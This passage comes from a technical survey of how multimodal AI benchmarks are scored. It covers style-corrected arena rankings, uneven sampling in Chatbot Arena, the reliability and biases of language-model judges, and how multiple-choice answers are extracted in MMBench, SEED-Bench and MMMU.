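Here σ turns a score into a probability, β is a model's strength, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature *f*, such as length, and γ_f is the weight of that feature in the votes. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) introduced a version with four features, namely length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. A model whose long answers helped it win gets a lower β than it would without the correction.

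Chou and colleagues found that length had by far the largest weight in the image votes they analysed, 0.27 overall, while bold text had 0.05 and lists and headings about zero. At that weight, one unit of their normalised length difference multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.27, about 1.3. The weight was 0.46 for captioning (odds of about 1.6) and 0.19 for homework questions. Chou and colleagues suggest that most models describe a picture adequately, so voters choose by style instead. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of captioning comparisons, compared with 31% for homework.

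After the correction, InternVL2, the highest-rated open model, and Reka Flash fell in the rankings for most categories. Both write unusually long answers for models of their class. Chou and colleagues suspect that some developers train models to give long or attractively formatted answers, and attribute InternVL2's high position largely to style. But a longer answer can also be more complete, and the formula can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for extra information.

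In *What Wins a Vote?*, the largest recent analysis of style and votes, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on French text answers from the compar:IA arena. When they adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. The effects on a single vote are small. For example, one standard deviation more bold text is associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 52.6%. These small effects can still change rankings because neighbouring models are so close. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

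Zilinskas and colleagues then found that correcting the ranking did not make it better at predicting results on tests with objective answers. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 after the full correction. The difference between 0.717 and 0.703 is well within the margin of error, so the data don't show that correcting for formatting makes the ranking worse, but they also don't support the view that it recovers a model's true ability. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

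An experiment that changes the formatting and keeps the content fixed can isolate the effect of formatting, which votes alone cannot do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two people each compared the same 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair formatted and the other in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, one of them 63% and the other 50%, and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs. Sixty verdicts are too few to rule out either no effect or a substantial one, but at least for these two readers, formatting alone was not a strong reason to prefer an answer.

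### Which models meet, and how often

A vote-based ranking also depends on which comparisons the organisers run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models, and found that on some days models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, ten times the highest rate for a developer such as the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the arena and believed its models were appearing too rarely.

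Unequal sampling makes some ratings more precise than others. It can also shift the ratings, because a single number per model simplifies results that depend on the model's opponents and the questions users ask. Companies whose models appear often also collect more user questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

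*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates it. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 6 points, the highest will on average be about 12 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. Eleven points is small compared with the range of the whole leaderboard but large compared with the gaps between many neighbouring models. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on about 140,000 votes on text, the OpenAI models in fourth and fifth place are 1.3 points apart, each with a 95% interval of about ±7 points.

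The organisers have since changed their method several times, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 they began giving less weight to comparisons that appear often. This reduces the influence of heavily sampled models but makes the ratings less certain, especially for image questions, where each model has fewer votes. Because the intervals now overlap more, Arena shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position.

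In September 2025 the organisers removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, along with image-generation requests that had been mixed in with the image questions. In May 2026 they added votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been using. The organisers now correct for both biases, including in the image ranking.

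Each of these changes can move a score while the model stays the same. Visitors, their questions and the set of opponents change too, so nobody can repeat an arena result exactly, an objection Liu and colleagues raised about human evaluation in general. Visitors vote for free, so the votes cost the organisers little, but Chou and colleagues note that a new model waits days or weeks for enough of them. For developers who need a result the same day, the same researchers selected 500 of the users' image questions and had GPT-4o vote in place of people.

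## Language models as judges of free-form answers

To grade free-form answers without people, a benchmark puts each question and the model's reply into a fixed prompt and sends it to another language model, the judge. The prompt also contains the grading criteria and scale, usually a reference answer or a written description of the image, and sometimes the image itself. The judge returns a score or a verdict, often with a short explanation, and the benchmark averages the results over all questions. The judge rates the quality of each answer, whereas the language model in MMBench only identifies which option a reply matches.

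Judge designs differ mainly in whether the judge receives a reference answer. With a reference, the judge only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, which it can often do even for a question it could not answer itself. Without one, it has to work out whether the reply is correct, so it tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself.

### Scores relative to GPT-4 in LLaVA-Bench

In 2023 the developers of LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, built a small test called LLaVA-Bench to measure how well their model handled open-ended requests. One part has 90 questions about 30 photographs. The other has 60 questions about 24 more varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches, each with a detailed description that people wrote. The grading has four steps:

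1. The tested model receives an image and a question and writes an answer.
2. A text-only version of GPT-4 receives the question and a written description of the image, and writes its own answer.
3. GPT-4 then acts as the judge. It receives the question, the description and both answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, with an explanation.
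4. The program reports the tested model's score as a percentage of GPT-4's.

The judge rates both the tested model's answer and GPT-4's answer, instead of using GPT-4's as a reference and checking whether the two match. The relative score is the tested model's score as a percentage of GPT-4's, so if the tested model gets 6 and GPT-4 gets 8, the relative score is 75. Dividing by GPT-4's score reduces the effect of a generous judge. If the judge adds a point to both answers, the raw score rises from 6 to 7, about 17%, but the relative score rises only from 75 to 78.

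On the second part, LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2 scored 38.1. GPT-4 graded its own answers in this design, so any preference for its own style would lower the relative scores of the tested models. It would probably lower LLaVA's the least, because LLaVA's developers trained it on conversations and descriptions that GPT-4 wrote. Part of LLaVA's lead may therefore come from the similarity of its style to GPT-4's.

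### Partial credit against a reference in MM-Vet

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 218 questions about 200 images. Most questions combine several abilities, such as reading a price tag and then doing arithmetic. GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. When a reference answer has several parts, an "and" marker between them means that a fully correct reply must contain all of them, and an "or" marker means that any one is enough.

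The prompt then shows GPT-4 seven graded examples:

| Question | Reference answer | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is x in the equation? | −1 and −5 | x = 3 | 0.0 |
| Same | Same | x = −1 | 0.5 |
| Same | Same | x = −5 | 0.5 |
| Same | Same | x = −5 or 5 | 0.5 |
| Same | Same | x = −1 or x = −5 | 1.0 |
| Can you explain this meme? | The names Iceland and Greenland are misleading, which is why the person has trust issues | Explains the names but leaves out the trust issues | 0.4 |
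| Same | Same | Explains both | 1.0 |

The last line contains the new question, its reference answer and the model's reply, with the score left blank for GPT-4 to fill in. The benchmark score is the average over all *N* questions,

S = (Σ sᵢ / N) × 100%,

where sᵢ is the score for question *i*. The same average over only the questions that involve arithmetic, for example, gives a score for that ability.

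The examples define how strict the judge should be. In the fourth, the reply includes a wrong solution, 5, but gets the same half point as a reply that gives only −5. As with the containment rules described earlier, a model can add a guess without losing points.

To test the judge, Yu and colleagues scored one system's replies to 138 questions by hand and measured the average size of the gap between the human and automatic scores. It was 0.042 for GPT-4 and 0.273 for keyword matching. The error in an overall score can't exceed the average size of the errors on individual questions, so on these questions GPT-4's overall score was within 4.2 points of the human one, and keyword matching's was within 27.3 points.

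Other judges did worse with the same prompt, with gaps of 0.137 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.144 for Gemini Pro and 0.178 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's gap was 0.063 even without graded examples, so the choice of judge mattered more than the examples. However, the system that wrote the replies was built on GPT-4, so the test may favor GPT-4 over judges from other companies.

### Judges that cannot see the image

The judges in both designs work only from text, so they cannot check a reply against the image. One LLaVA-Bench image shows an open fridge, and LLaVA answered yes when asked whether it contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. Its developers counted this as a mistake, because the fridge contains strawberries and yogurt but no strawberry yogurt. But the written description lists the flavour of one small cup as unknown, so a judge that reads only the description cannot rule out that LLaVA is right.

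This can lower or raise scores. If a model reads the label on that cup correctly, the judge may treat the detail as invented because it is missing from the description. If a model invents something that the description doesn't contradict, the judge may accept it. One remedy is to write a separate description for each question, though this requires human work every time. For a question about wheelchair access to a shop, the description would mention ramps and steps. The problem is smaller in MM-Vet because the reference already contains the answer.

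Judges that accept images don't need written descriptions of them. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), which proposes a way to make models invent fewer details, uses GPT-4V to judge answers about the 24 images from LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4V receives each image with two answers, one from the original model and one from the altered version. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail, and is instructed to ignore invented details when scoring detail.

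Seeing the image doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because the judge can misread it. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested how much the extra information can change a judge's ratings in a side test for *PRISMM-Bench*, a benchmark that asks models to find inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Eight models described the inconsistency in their own words, and three judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched the reference answer, once with the relevant figure or passage and once without it.

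When GPT-5 was the judge, the models ranked almost the same with and without the extra material (rank correlation 0.98). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.79. The extra material reduced the average score Gemini gave Gemma 3 12B from 2.24 to 1.78, which moved Gemma from fifth place to last. Since Selch and colleagues did not publish human ratings of these answers, it isn't clear which ranking is better.

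### How often judges agree with people

PENDULUM reports the highest agreement figure. Rahman and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 verdicts by GPT-5 and found that about 99% matched their own. If the judge made two errors in that sample, its true error rate is probably between 0.1% and 3.6%. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people only about 60% of the time, because the tested models got many questions wrong.

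The task was easy for a judge, though, because the replies were usually a single word or label. Under the prompt, GPT-5 must ignore capital letters and articles, treat "three" and "3" as the same, and accept common abbreviations such as "NYC". Some rules are generous. If the reference answer is "kitten, cat", the reply "cat" counts as fully correct, whereas MM-Vet would give partial credit if both words were required. Designers who use a language-model judge still have to set its strictness in the prompt.

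Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge of longer replies. It received the question, the image or other material, the reference answer, and the reply with its justification, and gave a score from 0 to 5. Three people scored the same replies, which came from three models answering 280 questions, 50 of them about images.

In all four categories (text, audio, video and images), the judge ranked the three models in the same order as the average human score. This is not very difficult with only three models, often far apart. On images, people gave Phi-4 an average of 2.22 and the judge gave it 2.24, although the three raters' individual averages ranged from 1.80 to 2.66. People rated Qwen-2.5 almost half a point above Phi-4 there, but the judge put it only 0.08 ahead.

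One of the image questions asks how many periods a timeline shows and what they are called. Phi-4 gave the correct number, four, but invented all the names. The judge gave it 3 out of 5. Someone who wants to know the names might give it 1, and the scale doesn't determine which score is right.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared model judges with people on free-form replies from six models. The model judges saw the image and rated single replies from 1 to 5, picked the better of two, or ranked several. Six of the researchers provided the human verdicts.

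The best judge, GPT-4V, chose the same winner as people in 77.3% of comparisons excluding ties, and 63.6% including them. The 77.3% figure is close to the rate at which experts agreed with one another on Chatbot Arena's image questions, although the questions and annotators differed.

Ratings matched human judgments less well. GPT-4V's ratings had a Pearson correlation of only 0.49 with the human ones, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Gemini reached 0.30, mainly because it gave most replies about 4 points and rarely gave 1 or 2. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 can't produce useful ratings, but it may still be able to pick the better of two replies.

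### Separate criteria

A single preference between two answers mixes several qualities, since one answer may contain more detail and the other fewer errors. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) therefore had 25 models compare two answers on one criterion at a time. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, use of visual details, absence of invented facts, expressiveness and clarity. Nine doctoral students provided the human verdicts, with three judging each case.

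The most accurate judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched the human verdict on every criterion for only 32.8% of open-ended prompts. For questions that require reasoning to a verifiable answer, such as maths problems, the figure was 53.2%. These numbers look very low next to 99%, but much of the difference comes from the way they are calculated. The open-ended part has 1,000 verdicts on 299 prompts, or about 3.3 criteria per prompt. o4-mini was right on 69.7% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get all the criteria right about

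0.697^3.3 ≈ 0.30

of the time, close to the measured 32.8%. Flipping a coin would give about 10%. The better figures to compare with other studies are therefore 69.7% for open-ended prompts and 80.9% for reasoning.

To remove easy cases, Xiong and colleagues also had three strong judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compare each pair of replies, and discarded the pair if all three chose the same winner. Judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of replies. The filter may also put those three models at a disadvantage in the results, because it removed every case where they were unanimously right.

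The judges also often preferred the same reply on every criterion when people did not. For 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts, people preferred one reply on some criteria and the other reply on others. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that was best at noticing such conflicts, picked the same reply on every criterion in about a third of these cases. UnifiedReward, a small model trained specifically as a judge, did this in more than four out of five. Asking a judge for separate scores on accuracy and style therefore doesn't guarantee that it assesses them separately.

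Judges also differ in which qualities they assess well. GPT-5 correctly identified the reply with fewer invented facts 75.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. On expressiveness, GPT-4o was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 58.6%. Switching between these judges therefore changes which qualities a benchmark measures well.

### Why short answers are easier to grade

Four differences help explain why the figures range from about 99% to about 70%:

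- **The reference answer.** GPT-5 had one in PENDULUM, so it did not need to understand the image. The judges in Multi-Crit had to check the replies against the image themselves.
- **The number of claims.** A one-word reply makes one claim. A paragraph may contain ten, and the judge has to find the wrong ones and decide how much each matters.
- **Human disagreement.** People rarely disagree about whether "3" matches "three", but often about which reply is more expressive. In Multi-Crit, Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.72 for open-ended prompts and 0.81 for reasoning, and the best judge was also more accurate on reasoning.
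- **The choice of cases.** Rahman and colleagues drew their sample at random, so it probably contained many exact matches that any program could grade. If 180 of the 200 replies were like this and the judge made two mistakes on the other 20, its accuracy on the difficult ones would be 90%.

Grading against a short reference answer is reliable enough that some researchers propose it as a replacement for multiple-choice questions. The evidence is weaker for long replies, where a judge may miss an error. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether judges notice errors in the work of text-only research assistants, which search for information and write reports. It plants one error in a report or a record of the assistant's work, then has a judge score the original and altered versions separately. The judge succeeds if it gives the original a higher score.

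The best judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all stayed below 55%. The best result for the final reports was 47.5%. A judge fails if it gives both versions the same score, so these results shouldn't be compared with a coin flip. Many of the failures may be ties, which happen easily if the scale has few steps. But a tie still means that the judge didn't lower the report's score for the planted error.

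### Two versions of GPT-4o

A judge model's scores can change from one version to the next, even if it agrees well with people. Zhang and colleagues had the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o grade the same replies by 12 models to the MM-Vet questions, using the same prompt. Both versions ranked the models in the same order, but the August version's scores were consistently 6% higher. It tended to give nearly correct replies 1.0, while the May version tended to give them 0.9.

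Raising a reply's score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.1, so if this was the only change, a 6% increase must have come from many replies. If 6% means six points on the 100-point scale, 60% of all replies moved up. If it means a relative increase, a model with 60 points gained 3.6, which requires 36% of replies to move up. Either nearly correct replies were very common, or the August version also gave higher scores elsewhere.

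The ranking of the models is reliable only if the same judge grades all of them. Suppose one developer reports 60 points using the May version of the judge, and another later reports 62 using the August version. The second model seems better, but the May version would have given it only about 58.5 (62/1.06). Researchers often copy results from earlier papers to save money, so this is a realistic mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem worsens when companies retire old versions, because nobody can then grade a new model with the old judge.

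Zhang and colleagues also take the identical rankings as a sign that model-based grading matches human judgement. This conclusion is too strong, because two versions of GPT-4o probably share many biases. If both score long replies too highly, for example, their rankings can match and still be wrong.

### Judges from different companies

Selch and colleagues' results show what happens when the judges are less closely related. These are the average scores from 1 to 5 that each judge gave when it had the relevant figure or passage, with each model's rank in brackets:

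| Model that wrote the answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge | GLM-4.5V as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.06 (1) | 2.80 (2) | 3.50 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 2.70 (2) | 2.94 (1) | 3.32 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 2.40 (3) | 2.13 (3) | 2.60 (6) |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 2.26 (4) | 1.98 (4) | 2.84 (3) |
| GLM-4.5V | 2.08 (5) | 1.94 (5) | 2.83 (4) |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 1.94 (6) | 1.66 (8) | 2.78 (5) |
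| Ovis 2 34B | 1.86 (7) | 1.74 (7) | 2.30 (8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.78 (8) | 1.78 (6) | 2.50 (7) |

Selch and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 often disagreed on scores, and that this moved some models by two or three places. In their published results, however, the rankings from these two judges differ by at most two places. Differences of three places appear only in comparisons with GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model. The rank correlation between Gemini and GPT-5 is 0.88 with the extra material and 0.93 without it. Between Gemini and GLM-4.5V, it is 0.83 with the material and 0.60 without it.

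The two judges' absolute scores differ more than their rankings of the models. GLM-4.5V gave the eight models an average score of 2.83, while GPT-5 gave them 2.12. The same answers by InternVL 3.5 8B received 2.78 from one judge and 1.66 from the other.

Some of the changes in rank come from models that are almost tied. As a judge, GPT-5 scored Gemma, Ovis and the small InternVL model within 0.12 points of each other, so slightly different scoring by another judge can reorder them. The published percentages also suggest that the test used only about 50 questions. The changes in rank are therefore a stronger reason to distrust small gaps than to avoid using a judge to separate strong models from weak ones. All three judges put Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the first two places.

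### Does a judge favour its own family?

In the table, Gemini ranks Gemini first and GPT-5 ranks GPT-5 first. Selch and colleagues say that judges clearly tend to favour models from their own family. But without the extra material, both judges put GPT-5 first, and Gemini gives GPT-5 a larger lead (0.20 points) than GPT-5 gives itself (0.05). GLM-4.5V doesn't favour itself much either, since it places its own answers fourth or fifth, as the other judges do.

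Shih and colleagues report that their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was slightly stricter than human graders, usually by 0.1 to 0.3 points. But in their results, the judge rated Gemini 2.5 above the human average in all four categories, by 0.27 points on average, and rated the other two models 0.15 points below it. This pattern is consistent with the judge favouring another Gemini model.

Gemini 2.5 also had the highest human scores, so another possible explanation is that the judge uses more of the scale than people do, which would raise the best model's scores and lower those of weaker models. Testing a strong model from another company and a weak Gemini model could distinguish between these explanations.

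Chen and colleagues also found that multimodal judges may prefer the answer in a certain position, or the longer one. Designers can handle the position bias by asking twice with the order of the answers swapped, as *Time to REFLECT* does for its direct comparisons. Length bias is as hard to correct for as it is in human votes. Xiong and colleagues mostly kept pairs of answers of similar length, which is reasonable in a test of judges but impossible in a benchmark that has to grade whatever the models write.

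### Repeated grading

The same judge can also give the same reply different scores. A model's temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of each word, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores still varied at temperature 0, so they graded every reply five times and averaged the results. *MM-Vet v2* (2024), the benchmark's successor, reports the same problem and solution. Selch and colleagues could not set GPT-5's temperature to 0 because it was fixed at 1 in their tests.

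Variation between gradings usually has a small effect on a benchmark score. In MM-Vet, most totals varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points between gradings. GPT-4V's total was 67.7, with a variation of 0.3. By the standard error formula given earlier, the choice of 218 questions alone creates an uncertainty of up to 3.2 points, about ten times GPT-4V's variation between gradings.

On LLaVA-Bench, the score varied by 0.3 points when GPT-4 graded one fixed set of LLaVA's answers three times, and by 2.0 points when LLaVA generated its answers three times. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 0.8 and 6.3. Most of the randomness came from the model being tested, so grading the same answers repeatedly would not have removed it.

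Repeating the grading also can't correct a difference between versions of the judge. Averaging five gradings by the August version of GPT-4o would give a more precise score, but it would still be 6% higher than the May version's. Repetition is more useful for single verdicts. Xiong and colleagues ran o4-mini several times and took a majority vote on each criterion. The share of prompts on which it judged every criterion correctly rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for open-ended prompts and from 53.2% to 57.9% for reasoning prompts. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, but other judges' gains were inconsistent.

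### Open-weight judges

Benchmark designers can use an open-weight model as the judge and keep a copy, so that no company can change or withdraw it. Open-weight judges have usually been less accurate, however. In MM-Vet, the best open judge had an average gap of 0.173 from the human scores, four times GPT-4's. The largest models in the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families were worse judges than some smaller ones, possibly because they followed the prompt less strictly.

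The gap between open and closed judges is smaller in later tests, at least for some tasks. In Multi-Crit, the best open judge agreed with people on 65.1% of individual criteria for open-ended prompts, compared with 69.7% for the best judge overall. For reasoning, the figures were 69.8% and 80.9%. In *Time to REFLECT*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was the best at judging planted reasoning errors. It scored 45.7%, compared with 37.1% for the best closed models.

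An open judge is a good choice for grading short answers against a reference, since the task is simple and the judge probably loses little accuracy, but it is riskier for long replies. A fixed judge also keeps its flaws. As the tested models improve, their replies may contain correct details that an old judge cannot verify, so their scores stop rising.

### Several judges

Combining judges to reduce the influence of any one of them can make grading less accurate. When Yu and colleagues combined GPT-4 with other models, the average gap from the human scores grew from 0.042 for GPT-4 alone to 0.090 for GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.150 for a group of five. They suggest that the other judges were not accurate enough.

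Averaging the judges' scores also probably doesn't cancel their errors. Each group's gap is almost exactly the average of its members' gaps. For GPT-4 and Claude, (0.042 + 0.137)/2 ≈ 0.090. This happens if people gave nearly every reply either 0 or 1, as is likely for questions with definite answers. A judge can then only score too low on a correct reply and too high on a wrong one, so two judges never err in opposite directions on the same reply. The median would work better than the average. If the correct score is 1 and three judges give 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the average is 0.73 but the median is 1.0.

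A mixed group of judges can also reduce favouritism, because each family's judge is only one of several. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family creates a new problem, because the models would then face different groups of judges, and Selch and colleagues found that some judges are far more generous than others.

### Reporting only the ranking

Since the two versions of GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order, a benchmark could publish only the ranking. This solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, provided that one judge grades every model at the same time. It doesn't help if the judges disagree about the order, as they did in PRISMM-Bench. A ranking would also hide gaps small enough to make readers cautious, such as the 0.12 points separating the models in sixth to eighth place.

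Developers also want to know how much a new model has improved, which a ranking doesn't show. It is more useful to publish every model's replies with the exact version of the judge and its prompt, so that anyone who adds a new model can grade the old replies again with the same judge. In MM-Vet, this takes 218 gradings per model, or 1,090 if the judge grades each reply five times. Yu and colleagues instead run a free online grader on their own GPT-4 account, so that every team gets the same judge without paying for it. The grader's scores stay comparable only as long as OpenAI offers that version of GPT-4.

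## Turning a multiple-choice reply into a chosen option

Many models don't answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, so a judge may be needed to identify the option they chose. Liu and colleagues found that a simple program could identify the chosen option in more than 99% of some models' replies to MMBench, but in only 65% of another's. When the program failed on a reply from GPT-4V, the model had typically refused to answer, worded its answer differently from the option, or mentioned several option letters.

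Every multiple-choice benchmark therefore needs a rule for such replies. MMBench, SEED-Bench, MMMU and MME-Industry (a benchmark of industrial images) use very different rules.

### MMBench: a program, then a language model

MMBench extracts the choice in up to three steps:

1. A program searches the reply for an option letter. If it finds one, that is the model's choice.
2. If it doesn't, GPT-4 receives the question, the options and the reply, and names the option closest in meaning to the reply. The prompt tells it to compare only the literal meanings and not to use its own knowledge.
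3. If the reply differs significantly from every option, GPT-4 returns "Z". No question has "Z" as its correct option, so the reply counts as wrong.

The prompt includes two worked examples with the same question, which asks for the main object in an image. The options are a teddy bear, a rabbit, a cat and a dog. The reply "A cute teddy bear" becomes A, and "Spider", which matches none of the options, becomes Z.

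GPT-4 isn't given the correct answer, so it can't grade too generously or too strictly, as a judge of free-form answers can. It can still err by matching a vague reply to the option that seems most plausible, which would raise the scores of models that give vague replies.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the second step adds when a model answers each question once:

| Model | Replies the program could read | Accuracy with the program alone | Gain from GPT-4 | Total |
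|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9 | +23.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5 | +15.0 | 79.5 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 85.7% | 47.9 | +8.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5 | +3.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8 | +0.8 | 82.6 |

The step changes the ranking as well as the scores. With the program alone, GPT-4V is just behind Gemini, but with GPT-4 added, GPT-4V leads by 2.5 points.

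The table also shows that replies the program couldn't read were often correct. VisualGLM gained 23.2 points from its 35.2% of unreadable replies, so about two thirds of them were right, a similar proportion to its readable replies. Only a third of Gemini's unreadable replies were right, probably because of refusals. Gemini declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which would account for most of its 2.5% of unreadable replies. Liu and colleagues estimated that answering every refused question correctly would raise a model's score on the test set by at most 2.4 points.

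### How often GPT-4 picks the wrong option

To check the extraction, volunteers read about 420 of the replies that the program could not extract an option from, a tenth of the total, and chose an option by hand. GPT-4 chose the same option as the volunteers 91.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Max did so about 85% of the time, and InternLM2-7B, a small open model, 87%.

An error rate of 8.5% sounds high, but it applies only to replies that reach GPT-4. For the share of all replies with a wrongly extracted option, multiply the two rates:

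- GPT-4V: 8.2% × 8.5% ≈ 0.7%
- VisualGLM: 35.2% × 8.5% ≈ 3.0%

The effect on accuracy is even smaller, because some errors swap one wrong option for another and others cancel out. The share of affected questions is somewhat higher under circular evaluation, which needs several replies per question. Even with the 87% agreement Li and colleagues cited as a reason to avoid this method, the shares would be only 1.1% and 4.6%.

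Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of extractor affects scores by evaluating the same models with GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and InternLM2-7B as the extractor. VisualGLM's score varied the most, by 1.4 points, and GPT-4V's varied by 0.3. Extracting the chosen option is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of language model than free-form grading, where two versions of GPT-4o gave scores 6% apart.

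The volunteers checked only replies from which the program could not extract an option, so they would not have caught replies that it misread. For example, a poorly written program could mistake the first word of "A dog is lying on the rug" for option A.

### SEED-Bench: ranking the options by probability

SEED-Bench's likelihood ranking avoids reading replies altogether. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole option is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In logarithms, an option *o* with tokens o₁ to oₙ scores

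S(o) = Σₜ log p(oₜ | image, question, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

and the option with the highest score becomes the model's choice. Li and colleagues give two advantages besides avoiding an extractor. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction to reply with a letter, and the order of the options cannot matter, because each one gets its score separately. The method also always produces a choice, so a model cannot refuse.

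One drawback is that longer options tend to score lower. Every probability is below 1, so each extra token reduces the product. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a golden retriever puppy. It assigns "dog" a probability of 0.05 and the three tokens of "golden retriever puppy" probabilities of 0.06, 0.9 and 0.6, for a product of about 0.032. The model chooses "dog", even though the first token of the more specific answer was more probable.

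The usual correction is to divide S(o) by the number of tokens. "Dog" then scores −3.0 and "golden retriever puppy" −1.1, so the longer option is chosen. But this can overcorrect. If the photograph showed a poodle and the model gave "golden" a probability of 0.01, the longer option would still be chosen, with a score of −1.7, because "retriever" is easy to predict after "golden".

Li and colleagues describe no correction for option length. The resulting bias is probably small when the four options are about equally long, as with "On the table", "On the chair" and "On the rug", but it could matter if the correct options are usually longer or shorter than the others.

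Models also assign some answer words higher probability than others, whatever the picture shows. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) audited the scoring code of eight multimodal benchmarks and found that probability-based scores reflect this bias.

### Why the method doesn't suit closed or reasoning models

To rank the options, a researcher needs the probability that the model assigns to each one, even though the model didn't write them. Anyone with a model's weights can compute these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the generated text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. All 18 models on SEED-Bench's first leaderboard had public weights.

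Reasoning models work through a question in writing before they answer, so the probability of each option immediately after the question reflects the answer the model would give without that reasoning. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking the options this way with letting the model reason first and extracting its answer with a program. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, five open models scored 3.7 to 11.8 points higher with the second method.

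Jo and colleagues propose answer regeneration, which combines reasoning with probabilities. The model first reasons as usual. It then receives the question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and the researchers compare the probabilities it then gives the options. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model.

When the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with the regenerated answer far more often. However, regeneration needs a second call to the model for each question, and the new answer sometimes differs from the original, so a model can get credit for a question it first answered wrong.

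### MMMU: search patterns and a random pick

About 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple-choice. Yue and colleagues' program extracts answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. The patterns match concluding phrases and numbers, so that a letter mentioned midway through a long explanation doesn't count as the answer. If the program finds no valid answer, it picks a random option for a multiple-choice question and marks a free-form reply wrong.

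Yue and colleagues' own baseline shows what the random pick is worth. Choosing at random on every question scores 23.9% on the test set, so if a share *u* of a model's replies contain no valid answer, the model gains about

23.9 × u points.

With 10% unreadable replies, the gain is 2.4 points, and a model that never gave a valid answer would score about 24%. The gain can change a ranking. For example, a model that answers 48% of the questions correctly and gives unreadable replies to 10% would score 50.4%, ahead of a model that always gives readable replies and scores 50%.

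Hasan and Lwowski found that 27% of the MMMU replies from Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, contained no clear option. At that rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 6.5 points, and they measured a gain of 4 to 7 points.

GPT-4V probably gained little from random picks. Refusals made up 3% of the 150 errors that Yue and colleagues examined, or about 1.3% of all questions. Since about a quarter of random picks are right, GPT-4V probably refused about 1.8% of the questions and gained 0.4 points.

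The random pick also means that scoring the same replies twice can give different results unless the program uses a fixed random seed. If 10% of replies are unreadable, the score typically varies by about 0.4 points on the 900 validation questions and 0.1 points on the 10,500 test questions.

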